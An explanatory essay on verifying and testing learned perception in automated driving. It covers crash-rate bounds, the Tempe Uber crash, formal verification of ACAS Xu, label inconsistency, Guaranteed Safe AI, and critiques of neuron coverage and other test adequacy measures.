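$$P(\text{crash}) = P(S) \times P(M \mid S) \times P(\text{crash} \mid S, M)$$

Here $S$ is a dangerous scenario and $M$ is a pattern of misses that could cause a crash in it. The first factor depends on traffic, the second on the detector and the third on how the car moves.

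Salay and colleagues work through the example of a car approaching a stationary car at up to 40 km/h. The moving car scans the road ten times a second with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A program keeps tracking the stationary car until the detector has missed it in nine scans in a row. Using simulation and a calculation of the car's motion, they found that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or about five scans. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses among the 55 or fewer scans of the approach.

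They then measured how often the detector missed the car directly ahead, ignoring all its other errors. It missed the car in 5.2% of scans in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, they raised these rates to 6.7% and 11%. The rate for crowded scenes rose more because they had only 67 crowded scans. At these higher rates, a dangerous pattern of misses occurs in at most about one approach in 10,000. They assumed one approach every 500 metres and, pessimistically, a crash every time the pattern occurs. The resulting limit is $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ crashes per scan.

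At ten scans a second, that limit allows one crash in about 126 hours of driving. The true rate could be far lower because the assumptions are cautious, but the calculation does not show that it is. About nine-tenths of the limit comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector's observed miss rate was slightly lower there. The team could next record more crowded streets, which might lower the limit without any change to the network.

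The calculation still relies on the weak assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this is wrong for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every scan. If one stationary car in 1,000 were missed in every scan, those cars alone would produce ten times as many dangerous approaches as the limit allows. They propose separate formulas for typical and unusual cars as future work. A team that used these formulas would also have to find out how common unusual cars are.

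The calculation also assumes that the rest of the car works as designed, that the system correctly judges the position and speed of any car the detector finds, and that the list of scenarios is close to complete. As possible evidence of completeness, Salay and colleagues cite a US list of situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. They note that it describes crashes by human drivers, and automated cars may crash in other ways.

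### A missing requirement: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no pedestrian crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the sequence of events.

The automated driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away and travelling at about 70 km/h, which left ample distance to stop. The system classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that braking could no longer prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable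 impact, and to rely on the human operator instead. The operator was looking down at her phone, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The system tracked her for the whole 5.6 seconds, so a requirement on detection distance would not have caught this failure. The system lacked a requirement to recognise people on foot anywhere on the road and predict where they were going. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' statement that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Fortune (2019) reports that Uber later told the investigators its revised software would have identified her and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that such a requirement was achievable.

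Uber also had no requirement to reduce speed when a collision was unavoidable. The rationale for SMIRK's main braking requirement includes one. The NTSB found that Uber's decision to rule out such braking increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber also kept the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off while its system was driving, and did not fully replace them.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite the crash as a notable example of harm from poor safety requirements. The missing requirements explain why the car did not brake by itself, but not the whole accident. The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. The contributing factors they listed include Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's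 own actions and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber could have foreseen the hazard of people crossing mid-road. Signs on the central reservation prohibited crossing there, and a brick pattern on the same strip looked like a footpath. The city counted 66 people on foot along that stretch on a day in June 2018, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. Accident records would not have helped, because they showed no injured pedestrians there in ten years. An engineer who walked the test route would have been more likely to identify the hazard.

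## Specifications and why perception has only partial ones

A requirement describes what must be true of the world, for example that the car stops for a pedestrian in its path. A specification gives a component's correct output for every input or, if it is partial, for some class of inputs. A programmer cannot write the braking controller from the requirement alone, because the requirement is about pedestrians and the controller receives only numbers from the rest of the car. The controller's 1.2-second braking rule is a specification that fits in one line of code.

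Engineers link the two through assumptions about the surroundings. They can write the link as

$$D, S \vdash R$$

which means that if the assumptions $D$ are true and the component meets its specification $S$, the requirement $R$ follows. For the controller, $D$ includes the grip of the tyres and the accuracy of the pedestrian's reported position. On ice the car may hit someone even though the controller meets its specification perfectly, because $D$ is false. The detector has a more basic problem. Its specification would have to define which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody has managed to write that definition.

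### A learned component with a written specification

Some learned components do not have this problem. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones and a test case in EASA's MLEAP project, originally looked up its advisories in a table of more than two gigabytes. For a prototype, developers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Two more quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, determine which network runs. The network scores five possible advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the one with the lowest score is the best.

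All of these inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can write down what the network must do. One property has the form

$$(\rho \ge d) \wedge (v_{\text{own}} \ge a) \wedge (v_{\text{int}} \le b) \;\Rightarrow\; s_{\text{COC}} \le c$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance between the aircraft, $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ are the speeds of the drone and the other aircraft, $s_{\text{COC}}$ is the score for "clear of conflict", and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are fixed numbers. The formula requires "clear of conflict" to get a good score if the other aircraft is far away and much slower than the drone. It covers infinitely many situations. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a fault between the tested points.

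*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten such properties with a program that searches for an input that violates a given property. If the program can show that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
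| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |
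| Three other checks for consistent advice within a region | 1 for each | Proved |

The network that gave wrong advice after "weak left" disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of the fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They left the 35 networks that broke the second property unchanged. Those networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the developers decided this was acceptable. The second property was therefore wrong, and they learned this only because they had written it precisely enough to check.

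Katz and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the result. Their program uses rounded arithmetic for speed, with safeguards against accumulated error, so its proofs are not fully guaranteed to be correct. The proofs also cover only the advice, and the team mentions verifying that a drone that follows it actually avoids other aircraft as a possible next step. In the notation above, they had proved parts of $S$ but had not yet shown that $D$ and $S$ together imply $R$.

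### The argument that learned perception cannot be verified

For a pedestrian detector, many engineers suspect that even the first step is impossible. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To verify a component, engineers need a specification to check it against.
2. Developers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write a specification for it.
3. So nobody can verify a learned perception component.

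Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, come close to this view. They say that one reason to use machine learning is that a function cannot be programmed. They also think learned models are unlikely to achieve ultra-high reliability, partly because specifications are unavailable.

The second premise does not hold for all learned components, since the developers of ACAS Xu had a table of correct answers and trained networks mainly to save memory. But it is hard to dispute for components that interpret camera images. In an example from Salay and Czarnecki, an engineer writes in formal logic that anything with a suitable arrangement of head, torso, arms and legs is a pedestrian. To check an image against this formula, a program needs definitions of a head and a leg in terms of pixels, which are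 just as hard to write. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. The formula is also only a sufficient condition, so it does not cover a child when only their head is visible above the bonnet of a parked car.

The argument is flawed because "specification" means different things in its premises. Nobody can write a complete specification that gives the right output for every image, but engineers can verify some requirements without one. Bensalem and colleagues themselves describe an error-rate specification for object detection as relatively straightforward. A team can check the limit of one missed pedestrian in 2,000 encounters without defining a pedestrian in pixels, as long as someone can tell whether a pedestrian was there in each test encounter.

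The argument rules out a proof that the detector is right on every possible image, but not statistical testing or proofs of narrower properties. Lacking such a proof is a real disadvantage compared with ACAS Xu, where a proof covered every point in a region. Testers also depend on whoever or whatever supplies the right answers.

### What partial specifications can rule out

Some useful properties of a pedestrian detector don't depend on a definition of a pedestrian. If a tester mirrors an image, the detector's boxes should move to the mirrored positions. The detected position of a person walking across the road should not jump 20 metres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart. A computer can check both properties on millions of unlabelled images, and any violation exposes a fault. However, satisfying both properties doesn't show that a detector is good, because a detector that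 never reports anyone also satisfies them.

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) offers a property closer to the hazard. It counts a detection as safe if the predicted box strictly contains the box that a person drew around the pedestrian. The rule makes sense for braking because a controller that receives too small a box may overestimate the room it has. If the boxes are too small, the paper recommends cautiously correcting the network's output instead of retraining.

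The property depends on the drawn box, so it applies only to images that someone has labelled. It also addresses only one of the car's two hazards. A box around the entire image contains every pedestrian in it, but a car that received such boxes would brake for people on the pavement. The team would need a second property to limit needless braking.

Developers can also change the component so that more of it can be specified. Mohseni and colleagues suggest breaking it into a hierarchy of smaller algorithms, each with a smaller task. One network might find heads and another legs, while ordinary code checks whether the parts could belong to one body. Engineers could specify the ordinary code completely. The grounding problem would remain in the two networks, but a tester could see which one had failed.

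### Using people as the reference

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) bases reliability requirements for machine vision on what people can see. For the braking car, a team could take images in which people recognise the pedestrian and gradually add fog. The detector must recognise the pedestrian as long as people still do, and the requirement stops applying once most people fail. The team doesn't have to define a pedestrian, and it can set the fog limit by experiment instead of guessing.

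Human perception is probably the best available reference for how much disturbance a detector should tolerate, but it is less convincing as a safety requirement. Drivers hit pedestrians in dark clothing partly because they do not see them, so a detector that fails wherever people fail would reproduce some of the accidents the system is meant to prevent. Conversely, a person who studies a still image for several seconds may find a pedestrian that no driver would notice in time. A manufacturer would still have to show that the human reference is strict enough to keep the risk tolerable. A radar or thermal camera might also let the car do better than people at a reasonable cost.

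### Data as the specification

The most common reply in practice is that "data is the new specification", a slogan quoted by Bensalem and colleagues. On this view, the labelled images define the correct outputs, and developers manage them as carefully as they would a written document. This does not answer Salay and Czarnecki's objection that a finite list cannot cover every input. The labels may also be inconsistent, whereas the correct output in a specification should not vary.

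People do not always label the same example the same way. In a study by Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they agreed with their own earlier labels 81.7% of the time, which means they changed about 37 labels each. The change was statistically significant for six of the nine. The researchers attribute such inconsistency to "concept evolution", in which people's idea of a category changes as they see more examples.

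If the labels are the specification, each of these experts wrote two specifications that conflict on about 18% of the pages. A program that reproduced an expert's first labels perfectly would fail that share of its tests against the expert's second labels for the same pages.

The figure does not apply directly to pedestrians, because the study had nine participants and a topic such as travel has vaguer edges than a human body. The closest comparison with images comes from *ATLANTIS* (2021), a dataset of rivers, lakes and other water. Three annotators relabelled 52 images, including many chosen because they were easy to mislabel. Their labels matched the approved ones for 90% to 95% of pixels on images that each had labelled before, and for 79% to 84% over all 52 images, most of which a given annotator had probably not labelled before. The annotators were thus more consistent with themselves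 than with one another, which suggests that each interpreted the rules differently.

Labels in driving data vary too. For *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, researchers relabelled a driving dataset three times to stated criteria and tested three modern detectors against the results. The detectors' measured performance changed with the labels. Correcting clear mistakes helped only some of the networks to predict real objects, and a few cases remained arbitrary even after the relabelling. A threshold such as SMIRK's 93% therefore has a definite meaning only together with a particular set of labels. (SMIRK avoids the difficulty because its simulator knows exactly where it has placed each pedestrian.)

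Written labelling rules help, but *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) points out that no finite set of them covers every case. For example, one rule depends on whether a person has a foot on the ground, but a parked car may hide both feet. In the paper's experiments, a modern pedestrian detector performed better when highly ambiguous examples were removed from its training data. Removing such examples from the test data would be a mistake, because the car will encounter similar cases on the road.

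Much of this ambiguity is irrelevant to the hazard. Annotators may disagree about whether someone pushing a scooter is a pedestrian or a rider, but the car must not hit that person either way. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system switched between several classes for a woman pushing a bicycle, and braking should not have depended on which class was right. A team can remove many disputes by labelling what the requirement refers to, such as any person in or near the car's path, instead of the finer classes that researchers commonly use.

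Disputes over barely visible people will remain. Bensalem and colleagues divide a network's error into error from imperfect training, error from the choice of network design, and the Bayes error, which no classifier can avoid. The Bayes error is above zero whenever different people label the same image differently. If seven people in ten see a pedestrian in a dark smudge, even the best possible detector's output will differ from three of their labels. Better training cannot reduce the Bayes error, but better data can, such as a second sensor's record of what the smudge was.

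Even a small share of wrong labels matters at the error rates that safety requires. Suppose the braking car's detector is allowed to miss one pedestrian in 2,000 encounters. If one test label in 200 is wrong, there are ten wrong labels for every permitted miss. Testers can recheck the encounters where the detector and the label disagree, which takes little work and corrects most of the wrong labels. But they won't find pedestrians whom both the annotator and the detector overlooked, such as a person in a dark coat, and the car would not brake for them.

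### The semantic gap in certification

The missing specification makes it harder for assessors to approve products. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) examine how safety components for industrial machines could pass assessment under EU law in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (homologation is the official approval of a product type). They use "semantic gap" to mean the lack of a specification that concretely relates inputs to outputs. As in aviation, this gap prevents each requirement from being traced to the part that implements it.

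An assessor may test whether a sensor detects a black cylinder as a stand-in for a person's leg. This is a sensible test for a simple light-based sensor, because a dark trouser leg of similar size reflects about as little light as the cylinder. But a neural network can learn to recognise black cylinders without getting any better at recognising legs. Tests based on a published catalogue of objects would then measure only how well the network had memorised the catalogue.

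Locherer and colleagues suggest that the authority could keep its own representative test data hidden from developers. This would prevent memorisation, but the authority would then have to choose and label the images, with all the difficulties described above. Their main proposal is a safety case with "precise claims", each of which turns a safety requirement into a measurable property of the model. They acknowledge that deriving such claims is very hard, and they do not work through a real component. The paper describes the problem convincingly, but its "missing link" is a format for the answer, which engineers would still have to find.

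### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious response is to specify the whole system instead of the detector. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of approaches with three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in that model or a bound on the probability that it fails to. The position paper is mainly about AI systems far more capable than a pedestrian detector, but automated driving is one of its examples.

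The proposal has a good answer to the argument from missing specifications, because engineers can specify safety for the car as a whole even if they cannot specify correct detection. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but a collision is easy to define in terms of the positions and speeds of a car and a person. Such a specification also describes the harm directly. A proof at this level would account for how missed detections cluster and how the controller responds, which a detector's accuracy figure leaves out.

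Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that testing alone cannot give the assurance that society expects of dangerous technology, because testers may fail to find the serious faults. In their example, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while a deeper theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. With that theory, engineers could calculate whether a bridge would stand under loads it had never carried. A world model is meant to allow the same kind of calculation for an AI system.

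The proof is only as reliable as the world model, which someone also has to validate. For a car with a camera, the model must include either how people, clothing, light and rain produce an image, or how often and in what pattern the detector fails. Modelling the image brings back the grounding problem, while the failure pattern is a statistical claim that engineers can obtain only from data. Some versions of the approach let the formal specification use a neural network to recognise human concepts, so the specification used to judge the pedestrian detector would itself contain another pedestrian detector.

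Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection. Their first reply is that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each time step. A property proved in the model for $n$ steps then holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

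This calculation requires a very low error rate. At ten images a second, the braking car goes through 36,000 steps an hour. For the calculation to guarantee at most one failure in a million hours, $\varepsilon$ has to be about $3 \times 10^{-11}$, or one error in 36 billion steps. Many errors in the model would be harmless, so the real risk could be much lower than this bound, but engineers would have to know which errors are harmless to claim a lower figure.

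Because nobody can predict how people will behave, the paper recommends listing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every one of them, so that the proof does not depend on forecasting what a particular pedestrian will do. This can make the car very cautious. For example, if the set includes anyone on the pavement suddenly running into the road, a provably safe car has to creep past every bus stop. Engineers can leave that behaviour out, but then the guarantee does not cover it.

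Another reply is that the objection applies to every approach. Any claim that a system is safe rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is the best reason to build such models even when they fall short of a guarantee. For example, Salay and colleagues' crash calculation contains a small world model, and readers can challenge its assumption that misses are independent because the paper states it. But the reply shows only that the approach is no worse than testing in this respect. The assumptions may still be false, and people may trust a proven result more than its weakest assumption justifies.

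Later methods are designed to work with a less detailed model. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts with a controller that would keep a car safe if its perception were perfect. In the example, networks estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead and the car's offset from the centre of its lane, and their errors can grow in rain and fog. Engineers bound these errors with a "perception contract", which does not describe how the networks turn pixels into numbers. The method then corrects the networks' output so that the whole system stays within safe limits.

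This approach turns the missing specification into a quantity engineers can measure and links the measurement to a safety property of the car. Someone still has to show that the contract holds in weather the data did not include. The approach also suits measurement errors better than missed detections. If the network reports 30 metres when the true distance is 26, a correction can allow for the difference, but if it fails to detect a vehicle, it gives no distance to correct.

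## Test coverage and what a passed test suite shows

*A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler et al., 2022) defines testing as determining a system's properties, which engineers can then compare with its requirements. No team can test every input, so teams need a rule, called a test adequacy criterion, for deciding when they have run enough of the right tests. Most criteria measure coverage, which is the share of items on a list, such as lines of code or kinds of weather, that the tests reach.

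Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a coverage score is usable only if adding tests never lowers it, test order does not affect it, and it has a known maximum, without which a team cannot tell when to stop testing.

### Covering lines of code

The controller's braking rule takes three lines of code:

```
brake = 0
if time_to_collision < 1.2:
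    brake = 100
```

A test at 2.0 seconds runs only the first two lines. If the programmer typed 10 instead of 100 on the third line, this test cannot reveal the mistake, but the coverage report shows that the line never ran. The tester adds a test at 1.0 seconds, which runs all three lines and exposes the weak braking.

Coverage is informative here because the input determines which instructions run. All times above 1.2 seconds run the same instructions, so a test at 2.0 seconds is also good evidence of how the code behaves at 5.0 seconds. But full coverage doesn't prove the code is right. If the programmer typed 0.12 instead of 1.2, tests at 0.1 and 2.0 seconds would run every line and pass. To find that mistake, the tester has to test close to the limit stated in the requirement.

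A neural network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions that run for every image. A picture of an empty road and a picture of a child use the same lines of code, and the results differ because of the pixels and the parameters. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, and those ten inputs executed 100% of the code in every network. Such a test can show that the program runs without crashing, but it gives almost no information about which pedestrians the network will miss.

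### How neuron coverage works

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron is one of the small calculating units in a network, and it outputs a number for each image. They treat a neuron as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold $t$. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : out(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

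Suppose a network has four neurons, the threshold is 0.5, and the team has two test images.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in daylight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Cyclist in daylight | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Activated at least once? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The image of the adult activates two of the four neurons, which gives 50% coverage, and adding the image of the cyclist raises it to 75%. To reach 100%, the team would look for an image that activates neuron 4. But the score depends heavily on the threshold. Coverage from the same two images is 25% at a threshold of 0.75 and 100% at 0.15.

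Pei and colleagues expected neuron coverage to show how many of a network's learned rules the tests had exercised, because different neurons tend to respond to different features. They had some evidence for this from a 268-neuron network that reads handwritten digits. Two images of the same digit activated an average of 74 neurons in common, compared with 46 for images of different digits.

A network that distinguishes faces from cars illustrates the danger of low coverage. It might mistake a clown for a car because of the red nose, and random test images rarely include clowns. Neuron coverage would not necessarily lead a tester to the clown either, because it counts each neuron separately. A red car could activate the neuron for "red" and an ordinary face the neuron for "nose", so both would count as covered without a clown. Counting combinations of neurons would solve this, but 268 neurons,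 each active or inactive, have up to $2^{268}$ combinations, or about $5 \times 10^{80}$.

The DeepXplore program also generates new tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and gradually alters an image until the networks disagree, while trying to activate unused neurons. At least one of the disagreeing networks is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the image. Starting from 2,000 road images, the program found more than 1,700 disagreements for each of three steering networks. In one case, slightly darkening an image made a network steer into a guardrail.

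The program clearly finds faults, but it is less clear that neuron coverage helps. Pei and colleagues ran it three times on 2,000 digit images with and without the coverage goal. The goal raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and cut the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They consider this worthwhile because the images became more diverse, and many disagreements may have the same cause. However, they measured diversity by how much the pixels differed from those in the original image, which does not show how many separate causes the program found.

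### The studies of 2019 and 2020

Two groups soon questioned whether neuron coverage and similar measures explained why such programs found faults. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short, preliminary paper, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) examined criteria that divide a network's possible internal states into many small regions. They found adversarial examples throughout these regions, but natural images only very sparsely. A program that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find them whether or not it aims for high coverage. Li and colleagues concluded that this search more likely explained the earlier successes.

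Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They took two standard methods for generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images for eight networks, including two that steer a car. They then checked whether suites with higher neuron coverage were better in three respects, obtaining 64 results for each.

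| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of altered images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look, according to automatic measures | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers are spread over the possible outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

In this experiment, aiming for higher coverage usually did not improve the tests and often made them worse. The result is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests. It is weaker evidence about ordinary test images, because Harel-Canada and colleagues counted only successful adversarial attacks as defects. They do not call neuron coverage useless. They also note that earlier research had cast doubt on whether code coverage correlates with defect detection in ordinary software.

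### Newer measures

Researchers have since proposed many alternatives. Some divide each neuron's output range into sections and count the sections that the tests reach. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a strict criterion from ordinary software testing, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. Criteria of this kind can require a lot of computation, which for one of them grows with the square of the number of neurons and roughly the square of the number of tests, according to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026).

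Neural Coverage (NLC), published in 2023, does not require a chosen threshold. It measures how much neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim and colleagues show that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite still includes the first two tests.

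NLC ignores any test that would lower its score, so the score depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with +5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the score is 62.5, while in the opposite order it is 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found differences of up to 10.42% between the highest and lowest scores. NLC also has no maximum, and in all their experiments the network's last layer contributed over 89% of the score.

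Two of these critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped devise a rival measure, surprise adequacy, based on how much a network's internal response to a test differs from its responses to the training data. Their objections to NLC are still convincing, because anyone can check the arithmetic. They also accept that NLC may be useful for guiding programs that generate tests.

Of the newer measures, input distribution coverage has the most favourable result. Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. A separate network learns a small set of features that describe the inputs, and the measure counts the combinations of these features that appear in the tests. It does not use the neurons of the network under test.

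Researchers have mostly judged coverage measures by their response to adversarial examples, and Kim and colleagues say that no comprehensive collection of real faults exists to use instead. One substitute is to create faulty networks on purpose and count how many a test set exposes. When Kim and colleagues tried this in a small experiment with 101 faulty networks, the ordinary test images exposed 44. Slightly altered images, which had not changed the original network's answers, exposed 46, so each set missed more than half of the faulty networks.

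There is still no agreed measure of test coverage for neural networks. *ADEPT* (Kao and Fahy, 2026) presents a tool that runs several coverage measures on the same network, because researchers could otherwise spend days or weeks getting separate prototypes to work. This tool makes comparisons easier, but a car maker would still have to decide which score matters for the hazard it is addressing.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage means the tests exercised the features the network learned, which may only show that the test data have the same biases as the training data. If the training images contained no wheelchair users, the network may have no neurons that respond to wheelchairs, and test images without wheelchairs could still reach 100% coverage. This objection would apply even to a much better neuron-based measure.

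### Covering the operating conditions

Engineers can avoid this problem if they measure coverage by what the tests contain, such as weather conditions, instead of by what happens inside the network. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl recommend using both kinds of measure together. They also note that measures based on a network's structure can take a lot of work because developers retrain their networks so often. A list of weather conditions to test stays the same after retraining.

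For the braking car, engineers could divide the operational design domain into ten factors, such as weather, light, road surface, clothing and the pedestrian's distance, and give each factor five values. The number of combinations is

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

At one minute each, testing all of them on a track would take more than 18 years of continuous driving.

Pairwise testing requires far fewer tests than testing every combination of values. The tests are chosen so that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations to cover. A single test covers 45 of them, one for each pair. For example, a test with rain, dusk and a dark coat covers rain with dusk, rain with a dark coat, and dusk with a dark coat, among others. A few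 dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 1,125.

This saving depends on failures arising from one factor or from two together. Suppose the detector misses people only when dusk, a dark coat and a wet road coincide. There are 15,000 such three-way combinations, and each test covers 120 of them, so 40 tests can cover at most 4,800, or about a third, and could easily miss the dangerous one.

Pairwise testing also assumes that one test of a combination is enough. That assumption is reasonable for a program whose behaviour depends only on the listed settings, but two images with identical settings can differ in thousands of pixels. If the detector misses one in ten people who wear dark coats at dusk, a single test of that combination will pass nine times out of ten. A team testing a network needs many different images for each combination, especially the dangerous combinations.

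### Stop signs and railway tracks

The list of factors may itself be incomplete, as Sahu and Carlan found in a case study on railway tracks in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (2024). They trained a network on 4,200 images to mark which pixels show track and other things, and tested it on 1,000 more. The images had labels such as "fence", "human" and "rail track", and the test set contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7% coverage).

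The weather labels included sun, rain and cloud, but not fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to every test image, the score for overlap between the predicted and true areas fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. The coverage figure had not shown this weakness, because a condition with no label does not count as a gap.

Sahu and Carlan recommend including every relevant label, which is easier for known conditions than for unforeseen ones. They describe a related method, CV-HAZOP, which combines a list of physical quantities with words such as "more". For instance, combining "light intensity" with "more" would prompt an engineer to think of overexposed objects. Working through such a list would probably lead the engineer to consider fog, but it cannot guarantee that nothing is missing.

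In a second case study, they tested a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33% of the signs in the original images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow. They also generated images to produce the patterns of neuron activity that the test data lacked, and the network missed the stop sign in 98.33% of these. This last figure is hard to interpret because a camera might never record such images, and Harel-Canada and colleagues' results on naturalness are a reason to doubt that one could.

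Sahu and Carlan call a test dataset good if it reveals defects, and adequate if it reveals defects of every kind identified as critical to safety. Their method is to repeatedly choose a measure of data quality, add the data it shows to be missing, and check whether the network's score falls. A fall means the new data have exposed a weakness. Their two case studies show that this can work, but the fog and snow in the images were artificial, so part of the fall may be due to how these effects were drawn. Sahu and Carlan used artificial effects because their resources were limited, and they leave open whether such data can replace real images.

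### Scenarios in simulation

Engineers can also test the whole car in simulated scenarios, such as one in which a child steps out from behind a parked van at a given speed while the car is a given distance away. They set ranges for the speed and the distance, and a program generates variations by combining values systematically or by searching for the combinations that bring the car closest to a collision.

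Simulation makes it practical to run many more tests. If each of the 9,765,625 combinations takes ten seconds, a thousand computers can run them all in about 27 hours. But with fifteen factors instead of ten, the same computers would need almost ten years.

The results apply to real roads only if the simulation is realistic in the ways that affect the network's output. DeepXplore, for example, simulates changes in lighting by making every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount. At real dusk, headlights appear, shadows change and the camera image becomes grainier. A network could perform well under the uniform change and still miss people at dusk, or the reverse.

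A team can check a simulator by recreating a sample of recorded encounters in it and comparing the detector's results on the real and simulated versions. The team should compare them encounter by encounter, because a detector might miss 5% of pedestrians in both versions but miss different people. Good agreement in clear weather is little evidence of good agreement in fog. This limitation is serious because teams most need a simulator for conditions that are rare or dangerous to record, where they have the fewest real images to check it against.

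### Why coverage does not give a failure rate

The kinds of coverage differ in what they can support.

| What the tests cover | Does it help to find faults? | Does it show breadth? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Yes in handwritten code, hardly at all in a network | Only for the program's instructions |
| Neurons | The evidence is mostly negative | At most for features the network has learned |
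| Learned features of the inputs | Possibly, on early evidence | Only relative to the data used to learn the features |
| Pairs of operating conditions | Yes, especially if one or two conditions cause the failure | Yes, for the conditions on the list |
| Simulated scenarios | Yes, but the team must check that failures also occur in reality | Yes, within what the simulator can represent |

None of these coverage measures gives a failure rate, because coverage records only whether the tests included a condition. A failure rate, as in Pai's formula, combines the detector's errors with how often each input occurs in use.

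Suppose the detector misses 30% of pedestrians in fog and 0.1% otherwise, and one pedestrian encounter in 100 happens in fog. On the road it misses about 0.4% of pedestrians. A test suite with equal numbers of images from five kinds of weather, one of them fog, would give a miss rate of about 6%, and a suite without fog would give 0.1%. A team that keeps adding difficult images, as Sahu and Carlan suggest, will learn more about the detector's weaknesses, but the miss rate in testing will move further from the rate on the road.

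The braking car's developers therefore need separate test data for finding faults and for estimating a miss rate. They can fill the first set with rare and difficult conditions. The second must either contain encounters in the same mix as on the road or come with reliable figures for how common each condition is, so that they can weight the results.

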